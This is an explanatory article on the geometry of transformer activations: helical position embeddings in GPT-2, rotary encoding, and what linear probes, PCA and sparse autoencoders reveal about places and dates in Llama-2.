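# How transformers represent position and continuous quantities: lines, circles and helices in activation space

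## How a quantity can be stored in a vector, and how to test for it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current large language models. It processes text as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and much of what it must track is numerical, such as a word's position in the text, the size of a number, the year of an event, or the number of characters already in a line. Researchers have found that the vectors for successive values of such a quantity often lie along a smooth curve, which may be a shallow arc, a circle, or a helix like the thread of a screw. The most common tools for reading a model's internal state are designed to find straight directions, and they can recover a quantity stored along a curve without revealing that the curve is there.

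### Inside a transformer

The model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this arrangement as a residual stream. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. An activation is a token's vector at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because every layer adds its output to the same vector, a single activation holds many pieces of information at once. Layers can keep them apart by writing them into different subspaces, which are flat slices of the whole space.

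Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the activations of the current and earlier tokens by a second learned matrix to get their keys. The dot product of query and key (multiply entry by entry, then sum) sets how much the head copies from each token. How a quantity is stored in activation space therefore determines which comparisons a head can make with it.

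Before a layer uses the stream, layer normalisation rescales it. Leaving aside some learned adjustments, *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes this as subtracting the average of the entries from each entry, then rescaling the result to length √d, where d is the number of entries. Many newer models use a variant called RMSNorm, which, as *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) explains, keeps only the rescaling. Both put every vector on a sphere, which removes its overall length but keeps its direction.

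### The values 1 to 100 on a line, a circle and a helix

The simplest way for a model to store a whole number t between 1 and 100 is to pick one direction v and store the number as tv, so that equal steps in t are equal steps along a line. If tv were the entire activation, normalisation would rescale all hundred vectors to the same point, because they differ only in length. Real activations contain other components, so changing t also changes the activation's direction. Normalisation preserves that direction and turns the straight line into an arc on a sphere.

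A circle takes two dimensions and stores t as (r cos ωt, r sin ωt), where r is the radius and ω sets how fast the point moves around the circle as t increases. With ω = 2π/100, the values 1 to 100 make one turn and 100 lands next to 1, which suits a repeating quantity like the day of the year better than a count. With ω = 2π/10, they make ten turns, so 7, 17 and 27 land on the same point and the circle stores only the last digit. A pair of directions that hold the cosine and sine of a quantity at one period is called a Fourier feature.

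A helix adds a height to the circle, so the value t is stored at the point (r cos ωt, r sin ωt, ct). With a period of ten, the angle gives the last digit and the height gives the size, so no two values share a point.

An attention head can do different things with each of the three shapes. On the line (with v of length 1), the dot product of the vectors storing two numbers s and t is st, which grows with both numbers whether or not they are close together. On the circle, it is r² cos ω(s − t), which depends only on their difference. On the helix, it is the sum of both kinds of term, r² cos ω(s − t) + c²st.

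One number is enough to locate a point on a line, a circle or a helix. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021), a review written for neuroscientists, calls this count of independent variables the intrinsic dimension, so all three shapes have intrinsic dimension 1. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) defines the embedding dimension as the size of "the smallest flat space that fully contains the manifold", which is 1 for the line, 2 for the circle and 3 for the helix. Bending a ring of wire out of its plane raises its embedding dimension from 2 to 3, but a single angle still locates every point on it.

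Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argue that a model would use three dimensions for one number because the next layer can then compute more functions of it in one linear step, meaning a weighted sum of the entries. From a line, such a sum yields only t itself, rescaled and shifted, while from the helix it also yields cos ωt, which peaks at 10, 20, 30 and so on, so a later layer could pick out round numbers directly. The more functions of t a model needs, the more dimensions the curve has to wind through. A model could go as far as giving each of the hundred values its own perpendicular direction. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, call that inefficient and a single dimension not expressive enough, and they regard a curve in a few dimensions as the compromise that models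 learn.

### What a linear probe can and cannot show

A linear probe is a regression from activations to a known quantity. The researcher runs many inputs through the model, stacks the activations as the rows of a matrix A, puts the true values in Y, and looks for weights W that turn one into the other. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, for example, choose W to minimise

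‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights to limit overfitting, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual score is R², which equals 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average, so a perfect probe scores 1. R² is most informative on inputs that weren't used to fit the probe.

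On the helix, the weights (0, 0, 1/c) return t exactly, so R² is 1 whatever the radius. The table shows this case for c = 1. Its last row adds a scheme with no curve. This scheme has ten perpendicular directions, one for each block of ten values (1–10, 11–20 and so on), and doesn't distinguish values within a block.

| How t is stored | Dimensions occupied | R² of the best linear probe | Points nearest to 40 |
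|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 1.00 | 39 and 41 |
| Circle, one turn | 2 | 0.61 | 39 and 41 |
| Circle, ten turns | 2 | 0.01 | 10, 20, 30 and the other tens (same point) |
| Helix, ten turns, r = 10 | 3 | 1.00 | 39 and 41 |
| Helix, ten turns, r = 50 | 3 | 1.00 | 30 and 50 |
| Ten separate blocks | 9 | 0.99 | 31 to 39 (same point) |

A linear probe gets the same score on the two helices as on the line. On the wider helix, 40 is about 31 units from 41 but only 10 from 50, which is directly above it, and three quarters of the variance in the vectors is in the two coordinates that the probe does not use. The probe does almost as well on the blocks, because it can weight each block's direction by the block's average value, even though the scheme does not order the blocks. On the one-turn circle, it recovers only about three fifths of the variance in the value, although every value has its own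 place there. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found that a probe for the number of characters in a line of text scored 0.985 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, even though the counts lie on a curve.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) formalizes this distinction. Linear representation means that the activation equals a sum Σ zᵢaᵢ, where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is a fixed vector. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation is close to zᵢ. The vectors aᵢ and bᵢ can point in different directions. For example, if two features have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), a probe for the first must have a dot product of 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (1, 1). The probe must therefore be (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from (1, 0). *The Linear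 Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) adds that feature directions and probe vectors follow different rules when the coordinates of the space change, so they are different kinds of object even though both are stored as lists of d numbers. A vector that reads a quantity well may therefore not be the right one to add to the activation to change that quantity.

### From directions to manifolds

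The probes rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which in its common form is the claim that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 formulation by Elhage and co-authors, and separates a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). A single counterexample would refute the strong version, and the survey lists several, including circles for weekdays and helices for numbers. The weak version is so loose that Lee and colleagues doubt it should be called a hypothesis.

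Much of the dispute is about what "linear" means. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and that a model's state is a sparse sum of such representations, with few present at a time. They reject only the first. Chris Olah, in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), likewise treats additive behaviour as what matters. Features should combine by addition, and a feature's vector should scale up as the feature gets stronger. Neither condition requires a feature to be one-dimensional.

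Modell and colleagues write the extended hypothesis as

activation = Σ ρ_f v_f

with one term for each feature f present in the input. The number ρ_f says how strongly the feature is present, and v_f is a vector of length 1 inside a subspace reserved for that feature. In the original hypothesis v_f never changes. In the extended one it moves as the value changes, and for a continuous quantity it traces a curve. The helix fits this account, up to a rescaling of its points, as one feature with a three-dimensional subspace. It is linear in the additive sense and curved within its own slice of the space.

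The literature calls such shapes manifolds. In mathematics, a manifold must look like a piece of flat space around every point, which a hundred noisy averages cannot establish. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) concede that their use of the term is "partly convention" and "partly hope". Empirically, they mean a curved, low-dimensional structure near which the activations appear to lie. Most other authors in the field mean the same.

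### Finding the shape without knowing the quantity

Unlike probes, principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't need labels. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. Researchers often apply it to the average activation for each value of a quantity and count the components needed to reach some share of the variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic give 80% as a common threshold. The choice of threshold can determine the conclusion. For the helix of radius 10, the first component alone holds 89% of the variance, so the helix would count as a line under the 80% threshold. For radius 50, the first two components hold about 75%, and a plot of those two would look like a ring and show almost none of the height. Olah warns against dismissing later components as noise, since they may be what keeps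 neighbouring values distinguishable.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a different approach. It is a small network trained to rebuild each activation x from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. An encoder turns x into a list z of non-negative activities, one for each dictionary entry or "latent", and a decoder adds up the entries' directions in those proportions to give a reconstruction x̂. In the version that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, present first, training minimises

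‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

that is, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the summed activities, which pushes most of them to zero. The alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activities. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used such a limit to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

PCA would describe the helix with three axes and use all three for nearly every value. In an SAE, as Engels and colleagues argue, the sparsity penalty discourages reconstructing a two-dimensional feature from two latents that are always active together, so the SAE is likely to use many latents for it instead. Each latent may then respond to one stretch of the curve, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling.

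### Four questions to put to a curve

The number of dimensions that hold most of the variance distinguishes a line from a curve and a compact curve from a scatter. This number alone is weak evidence about shape, because PCA can produce wave-like curves from data that merely change gradually.

The next test is whether neighbouring values are stored at neighbouring points. Modell and colleagues tested this on GPT-2's activations for the years of the twentieth century by linking each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measuring the distance from 1900 along the links. Ranking the years by this distance put them almost perfectly in calendar order (Spearman rank correlation above 0.99). The helix of radius 50 would fail this test despite its perfect R², because 11 is closer to 1 along the links than 2 is.

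A good score and an orderly picture may still have a simpler explanation. Gurnee and Tegmark consider one for their own maps. If a model stored only which country a place is in, as in the ten-block scheme, a probe could assign each country its latitude and draw a passable map that exists nowhere in the model. To check for this, they leave whole countries out when fitting the probe. In the numerical example, a probe fitted without the values 31 to 40 still reads them exactly from the helix, but it cannot recover them from the block scheme because it has no weight for the missing direction. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for comparing candidate geometries directly by scoring them on the same activations. It finds circles, lines and clusters for different kinds of temporal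 information.

The hardest question is whether the model uses the curve. Jazayeri and Ostojic note that even if an experimenter's linear decoder works well on brain activity, there is no reason to assume that the brain relies on one. In a language model, an experimenter can test this by changing the activation. To turn a stored 40 into a 45, they subtract the average activation for 40, add the average for 45, and check whether the output changes as it would for a true 45. Moving the activation five units along the helix's axis also makes a probe read 45, but it leaves the angle at that of a number ending in 0, so the resulting point is off the curve and corresponds to no value. If the output changes as expected after the first intervention but not the second, the model is using the angle, which the probe missed.

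## Token positions in GPT-2: a helix

GPT-2 is a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Attention does not depend on word order except through the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. GPT-2 therefore learns a position embedding for each of the 1,024 positions its input can hold, and adds it to the vector of the token at that position. In GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four sizes, each embedding has 768 entries. Training sets all 786,432 of these numbers, and nothing in the design forces neighbouring positions to have similar embeddings.

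In 2023 Adam Yedidia applied PCA to GPT-2 small's position embeddings and found that three components held about 90% of their variance. Plotted on those components, the embeddings form a helix that runs in order from the first position to the last. The helix takes up three dimensions, although a single direction would be enough to store a whole number from 0 to 1,023. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) credits the finding to Yedidia and to Adam Scherlis, who had explored GPT-2's embeddings in 2022.

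### The helix in nine models

Yedidia compared nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five that Stanford researchers trained on a public collection of web text. Eight show a clear helix, while the curve for GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's largest, is only faintly helical. The Stanford helices are shakier and have more loops, and three components hold less of their variance. In OpenAI's models, the earliest positions are further apart than the rest and lie partly outside the three-dimensional subspace. Dropping the first 100 positions substantially raised the share of variance in three components for OpenAI's models but made little difference for Stanford's.

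Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after rescaling both to length 1, provides a check without PCA's tendency to produce waves. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, found that in every size of GPT-2, the similarity between position embeddings oscillates with the distance between positions, as it would on a curve that turns back towards itself. If the embeddings merely drifted as the position increased, their similarity would fall steadily with distance. The curve in GPT-2 XL may therefore have turns that three principal components fail to capture.

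The first and last positions, 0 and 1,023, lie off the curve. Yedidia left position 0 out of the plots because it is always an outlier. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found the same two exceptions in the variance of each embedding's entries, which is exceptionally high at position 0, very low at position 1,023 and nearly constant in between. The last position is probably an outlier because it is undertrained. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so it was never trained to predict a token from the last position.

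Position 0 is different because many heads send a large share of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) connects this to the query bias, a constant vector that each head adds to every query. In layers 4 to 11, position 0's key points in much the same direction as the query bias, while other positions' keys tend to point away from it. Position 0 therefore gets a high score whatever the current token is.

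The position embeddings that form the helix are also nearly perpendicular to the token vectors. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports a maximum cosine similarity of 0.15 between the two, where 0 means perpendicular. Adding them together therefore mixes them very little.

### Why a curve could serve better than a line

A model often needs the token at a certain distance, such as three places back, and a helix lets a head find it with the same weights anywhere in the text. Write the embedding of position t as p(t) = (r cos ωt, r sin ωt, ct). The embedding of the position N places earlier is then

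p(t − N) = R p(t) − (0, 0, cN)

where R turns the first two coordinates back through the angle ωN and leaves the third alone. With a period of 20 positions and N = 3, the angle is 54 degrees, and R replaces x with 0.59x + 0.81y and y with 0.59y − 0.81x. Neither R nor the subtracted vector contains t, so one rotation and one translation work at every position.

Moving back N places along a straight line is a translation too, so the shift alone does not favour the helix. The difference appears in the attention scores. On a line, the score of the key at position j is a constant plus a multiple of j, whatever the query, so the highest score is always at one end of the range. On a helix, the score has the form

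A cos(ωj − φ) + Bj

and the query sets A, φ and B. If the query matrix applies R to the current position i, then φ = ω(i − N), and the cosine peaks at j = i − N.

The table shows the scores of a head at position 10 that should attend to position 7. The query stores the number 7 when positions are on the line, and the point for position 7 when they are on the circular part of the helix (radius 1, period 20).

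| Key position | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the line | 28 | 35 | 42 | 49 | 56 | 63 | 70 |
| Score on the circle | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

From position 10, the line gives the highest score to the current token, while the circle peaks at position 7. From position 11, the same weights would move the circle's peak to 8. From position 30, the circle alone gives equal scores to 27 and 7, which are one full turn apart. The height of the helix can break the tie, since a positive B gives the later position a higher score.

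The first transformers represented position with fixed sines and cosines of many periods. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) notes that a fixed linear map can shift these vectors by a given number of places. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) adds that their dot product, as on a single circle, is the same whether a token is five places ahead or five behind. An attention head that looks in one direction therefore needs something like R in its weights.

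Layer normalisation also makes a straight line less suitable for representing position. Suppose that position moves along a line in steps of 1, and that the rest of the activation is perpendicular to the line and has length 100. After normalisation, the first hundred positions span 45 degrees, while the last hundred of the 1,024 span only 0.6 degrees. Smaller steps would make the angles more even but bring all the points closer together. A curve that winds around at a steady distance from the origin can keep its points apart after normalisation.

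Gibson found that the position embeddings in GPT-2 small, medium and large keep a fairly steady length after the first 100 positions, and argues that this protects the token's content. If the token vector e and the position embedding p are perpendicular, their sum has length √(|e|² + |p|²), and normalisation divides by a number proportional to that length. With |e| = 3 and |p| = 4, the sum has length 5, and the token vector's length is 0.6 of that. If |p| doubled later in the text, this share would fall to 0.35, and the same word would look weaker just because of its position. Keeping |p| constant prevents this. Neither argument shows that training arrived at a helix for these reasons, and Luo and Love leave open whether the oscillation is useful or an artefact of training.

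### How GPT-2 finds the previous token

The simplest use of the rotation would be to attend one token back (N = 1), and GPT-2 small has many heads that attend mainly to the previous token. If these heads relied on the rotation, they would need precise position embeddings. Yedidia tested this by replacing each run of ten neighbouring position embeddings with their average, and the output hardly changed. Given a prompt to repeat the words "apple orange", the model still gave "apple" a probability above 99%, and it switched to "orange" when the prompt reversed the two words. Averaging in groups of 5 or 20 did equally little harm, but performance began to break down at groups of around 50 or 100.

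The main previous-token heads kept working too. The most precise, head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11), gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as any other distance. Averaging the position embeddings barely changed its attention pattern. Yedidia traced the missing information to the causal mask. Because each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, heads in the early layers can write something into the residual stream that changes from one token to the next. Stopping every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 visibly disturbed L4H11's pattern, even though the position embeddings were intact.

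To isolate what the early layers write, Yedidia ran prompts of one token repeated 1,024 times, so differences between activations could come only from position. At layer 2 the activations again form a helix. It lies in almost the same three-dimensional subspace as the original helix (the angles between the two subspaces are 8, 9 and 10 degrees) but follows a different path through it.

Heads such as L2H2, in layer 2, use the slope of this second helix. The query points along the curve toward later positions, so later keys score higher among those nearby. The mask removes every token after the current one, and the head lowers the score of keys that match the current token's own vector, so the previous token scores highest.

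A query separates neighbouring positions far better where its score is changing steeply than where it peaks. On a circle with a period of 400 positions, a query pointing directly at one position gives the next position a score only about one part in 8,000 lower. A query tangent to the circle at that position gives the two positions scores that differ by about 1.6% of the maximum score, more than a hundred times as much.

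L4H11 appears to combine the rougher signals of six such heads. Averaging the position information in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damaged that head's pattern, while the same change just before L4H11 had little effect.

GPT-2 small therefore does not find the previous token by rotating the original helix back one step. The helix still matters, because averaging in groups of ten leaves a coarser version of it, and head L2H2 depends on the slope of the representation that replaces it. Most of this evidence comes from plots of a few heads on a few prompts in one model.

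Kamoda and colleagues reached a compatible result for the first layer by multiplying out the model's weights, without running it on any text. They split each attention score into parts that come from tokens, from positions and from combinations of the two. One position part depends only on the key's position and rises almost steadily through the text, like the term Bj. Another depends on both the query's and the key's positions and oscillates, like the cosine. When a head attends from position 500, their sum concentrates attention on the nearest tokens, and the oscillation almost disappears in the final attention weights. Observed attention matched this prediction in head 7 but not in head 1, where a preference for tokens identical to the current one dominated.

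### The position part of later activations

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, devised a way to follow position through every layer of a model, including models without position embeddings. They ran thousands of text sequences through a model and split each activation at a given layer into four parts:

activation = global mean + position + context + residual

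The global mean is the average activation over all sequences and positions. The position part for position t is the average activation at t across all sequences, minus the global mean. The context part for a sequence is the average activation across its positions, minus the global mean. The residual is what remains, including most of what is specific to a single token. The position part at a late layer therefore includes everything that varies with position on average, wherever in the model it came from.

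The table gives their averages across layers for web text. The rank estimate is the number of dimensions in which the position part stands out from noise. The relative size is the ratio of the position part's largest extent along any one direction to that of the whole activations, after subtracting the global mean.

| Model | How it receives position | Rank estimate | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
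| GPT-2 | Learned embeddings | 11.4 | 0.84 |
| BERT | Learned embeddings | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM | Attention penalty that grows with distance | 10.2 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | Rotary encoding | 9.4 | 0.14 |

A rank of about 11 in GPT-2 is compatible with Yedidia's three dimensions because the rank counts directions that hold very little variance. Song and Zhong also report a stable rank of about 2 in nearly every layer of GPT-2. The stable rank is the total squared size divided by the squared size along the largest direction, so small directions add little to it. Ning and colleagues looked at six principal components in GPT-2's middle layers and found an orderly pattern in every pair, so the smaller directions also carry information about position.

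Llama 2 has a similar rank estimate, about 9, but its position part is much smaller: 0.14 on web text, 0.07 on Wikipedia articles and 0.21 on code. Within the layers, the stable rank of this part on web text stays between 1.00 and 1.44, so one direction accounts for most of it. A low rank estimate alone therefore doesn't show that a model has a helix like GPT-2's.

GPT-2's position part keeps its shape on code and other unfamiliar text, and BLOOM's does so even on random tokens, so the text's content cannot be the cause. By the final layer, the average activation is about 110 times as long as at the start and nearly perpendicular to its original direction, so the later layers do not simply pass the original embeddings along. The subspace for position can still persist while the whole activation turns, as Yedidia's small angles at layer 2 suggest. The position part shrinks towards the output,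 from a relative size of 0.97 at layer 8 to 0.08 after the last layer, where the activation is used only to predict the next token.

Song and Zhong also isolated the part of each attention score that comes from position alone. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, this part is highest at the current token for over 80% of positions. Because it changes smoothly with position, it is almost as high at nearby tokens, which biases these heads toward recent text in general.

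GPT-2 small also represents kinds of position that its embeddings don't supply. *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* describes a quick experiment in which seven random words, each one to three tokens long, followed a fixed opening. A linear classifier on layer 3 could often identify which of the seven words a token belonged to, even among tokens at the same absolute position, though it did worse on later words. The experiment did not test whether the model uses this information.

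### Models that learned other shapes

Learned position embeddings do not always form a helix. Luo and Love compared cosine similarities between position embeddings in OPT and Galactica, two model families that also learn them. Similarity oscillates with distance in the 350-million-parameter OPT model, as it does in GPT-2, but not in the 125-million model or the three larger ones they examined (1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion). Among the Galactica models, which were trained on academic papers, similarity oscillates in those with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, while in the 6.7-billion model it comes closer to a plain decline with distance.

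Training data matters as well as size. Models with GPT-2's architecture trained on Python code have different patterns, and copies of GPT-2 small trained on neuroscience articles show only a weak decline up to about 450 tokens. In a small transformer that Song and Zhong trained on addition problems, the position part was not smooth. Its slowest waves accounted for about half of the pattern of similarities between positions, compared with 99% in GPT-2. The helix is therefore one solution that training can reach, but these comparisons have not identified what determines whether it does.

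### Position in rotary models

GPT-2's scheme is now historical. Luo and Love note that families such as LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek use rotary position encoding, which can extend to longer texts, whereas a learned table simply has no entry beyond its last position. The method adds nothing to the residual stream. As EleutherAI, a research group, explained in 2021, it divides each query and key into pairs of entries and turns each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, the score is

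(R(m) q) · (R(n) k) = q · (R(n − m) k)

so only the distance between the tokens enters. GPT-2 would have to learn such a rotation in its query and key weights, while a rotary model has it built in. Some models leave part of each query and key unrotated, which *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) treats as rotation at zero speed, and in those entries distance plays no part.

Rotary models nevertheless contain traces of absolute position. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found two sources of these traces in models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. The first is the causal mask, which makes a head divide its attention among all the tokens up to the current one. If they all score equally, each gets a tenth of the attention at the tenth token and a hundredth at the hundredth. The second is the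 residual stream. The first token can attend only to itself, so if every text starts with the same marker, the activation there is always the same, and later tokens attend to it.

They found that absolute position explained between 25% and 31% of the variation in attention for the first five tokens, beyond what distance already explained, and less than 2% after the first 25. In a small Llama model, removing the single direction in the residual stream that best predicts position reduced the average effect by only 3%, and they conclude that the residual-stream part of the effect is spread over many directions. However, the test removes one direction at a time, so it cannot rule out a curve that occupies several.

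An earlier study had already indicated that later tokens derive their position from the first few. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, averaged activations by position in versions of TinyLlama, a small open model. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had distinct averages. By the seventh layer, all positions did. When they removed the position-specific part of the first four tokens from the attention layers of the rotary version, the averages beyond position 256 changed almost completely, and the model could no longer predict text. Removing it from positions 4 to 256 had almost no effect.

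Plots of a larger model, LLaMA-7B, look less orderly. Ning and colleagues found a long tail of early positions that leads into a dense cloud of later ones. They could not tell whether rotary encoding produces this shape or whether activations become more alike as each token averages over more text. They also averaged only 64 passages, compared with 32,000 samples in the TinyLlama study, so noise could hide a weak ordering inside the cloud.

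The most direct comparison of the two schemes comes from image models, which have no causal mask. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with learned position embeddings and four with rotary encoding, all of which divide an image into a grid of patches. The learned embeddings added position to the residual stream at the input, while the rotary models built it up through attention over the first few layers. When the researchers switched off the rotations in only the first six of twelve layers, the later layers rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure. The edge of the image served as the reference point. After four layers, linear probes identified the row or column of a border patch 95% to 100% of the time, but that of an interior patch only 14% to 56%.

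## Places and dates in Llama-2: what linear probes found

A language model has to learn from text where Lagos is or when Cleopatra died, whereas GPT-2 is given the position of every token as part of its input. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark showed that linear probes can read rough coordinates and dates from the activations of Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. They used the coordinates to draw a recognisable map of the world. Much of the later work is about whether that map comes from the model or from the probe. A separate question is what shape the places form in activation space.

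### Six datasets and one regression

Three of the six datasets contain places with their latitude and longitude: cities, lakes and buildings around the world, places in the United States, and places in New York City. The other three contain dated items: historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD; songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped world places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, because a model was unlikely to know them.

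They ran each name through the model and saved the activation of its last token at every layer. Because of the causal mask, this is the only token in the name that can attend to all the others. They then fitted a ridge regression, the penalised linear probe described earlier, from these activations to coordinates or dates, and scored it on held-out names. For comparison, they trained a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, on the same data. The table gives the results for Llama-2-70B, the largest model, at 60% of its depth. For places, R² is averaged over latitude and longitude.

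| Dataset | Names | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Probe accuracy rises with model size and, within each model, rises through the first half of the layers and then levels off. For world places, R² is 0.881 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.896 in the 13-billion one. For New York City, these two models reach only 0.219 and 0.237, so the largest model's advantage is greatest for the most obscure places. Probes on Pythia, a family of open research models, are much less accurate. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is due to training data, since Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens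 and Llama-2 on 2 trillion.

Asking the model for the location or date before giving the name barely changed the probe scores, so the model seems to represent this information even without being asked. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably, and writing the name in all capitals lowered them somewhat. For headlines, scores were higher when the probe used the activations at a full stop added to the end, which suggests that the model summarizes the headline there.

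Nonlinear probes predict the coordinates at most slightly better than linear probes do, which shows that the coordinates are linearly accessible. The places could still lie on a curved surface, since a linear probe can also perfectly recover the height of each point on a helix.

### Features for countries instead of coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raise the main rival explanation, that Llama-2 may store only which country a place is in, and the probe may learn where each country is. If places in France, Kenya and Argentina each activate their own direction, a latitude probe can give those directions weights of about 47, 0 and −34 and predict roughly the right latitude for every place in the three countries.

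Such a probe could score extremely well. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) assigned every place in the world dataset the average coordinates of its true country. This gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama-2 probe achieves. The main reported R² of 0.911 therefore does not rule out the country hypothesis.

Leaving out whole countries is a better test, because a probe can't learn a weight for a direction that never appears in its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark measured the result by proximity error, the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to a place's true location than its own prediction. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For Llama-2-70B, the error on world places rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when their country was left out of the probe's training data. Leaving out the state raised the error on US places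 from 0.121 to 0.188, and leaving out the borough raised it on New York City places from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance. The probe usually put a missing country in the right position relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees.

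Holding out whole countries is a weak test because a place can activate features for both its country and its continent. If French places activate a direction for Europe, a probe fitted on Spain and Germany will map that direction to a European latitude and longitude. The probe will then place France in Europe even if the model has no coordinates for it. Barenholtz controlled for this by holding out one continent at a time, using Llama-2-7B. R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average of the held-out places.

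Another test in the same study counts against the simplest form of the country hypothesis. Barenholtz subtracted from the activations everything a linear map could predict from the country label, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. If the activations held only country labels, nothing useful would be left. The new probe could no longer predict where in the world a place was, but it still ordered places within their own countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Llama-2-7B's activations therefore contain some information about location within a country. Features for regions, states or local languages could supply that information, so the result doesn't establish a continuous coordinate either.

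Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model uses a "discretized hierarchical mesh", an idea that lies between the two accounts. The model would have reference points at several scales and represent each place as a weighted combination of the nearest ones. A larger model would have more reference points and finer scales, down to the neighbourhoods of a city.

Probes generalize better to held-out dates than to held-out places. Leaving a whole century out of the training data raised the error on historical figures in Llama-2-70B only from 0.115 to 0.119. This would not happen if each century had a separate, unrelated direction. Barenholtz left out longer periods and found that probes could interpolate between the periods they were trained on but could not extrapolate beyond them. For three periods in the middle of the range, each a little over 200 years long, probes on Llama-2-7B had median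 errors of 97 to 133 years, compared with 101 years when the test figures came from all periods. For the earliest and latest periods, the errors were 509 and 337 years.

Gurnee and Tegmark also worried that a probe with up to 8,192 weights per coordinate could memorise much of its data, so they fitted probes to only the largest principal components of the activations. As they added components, the rank correlation between predicted and true values rose much faster than R². The leading components are thus enough to put places and events in roughly the right order, and the extra components let the probe convert that order into degrees and years. The first few components mainly separate kinds of entity, such as cities from natural landmarks, so the number of components needed for a good map doesn't measure the map's own dimension.

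A probe could also mislead if the model used a separate scale for each kind of entity. When Gurnee and Tegmark left all the places of one kind out of the probe's training data, the error for Llama-2-70B rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so most of the spatial information is shared across kinds. The error rose more for songs, films and books, from 0.159 to 0.271. Their predicted order was still largely right, and Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the error to a shift in the predicted dates, because the three kinds of work are unevenly distributed over time.

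### The same probes on static word embeddings

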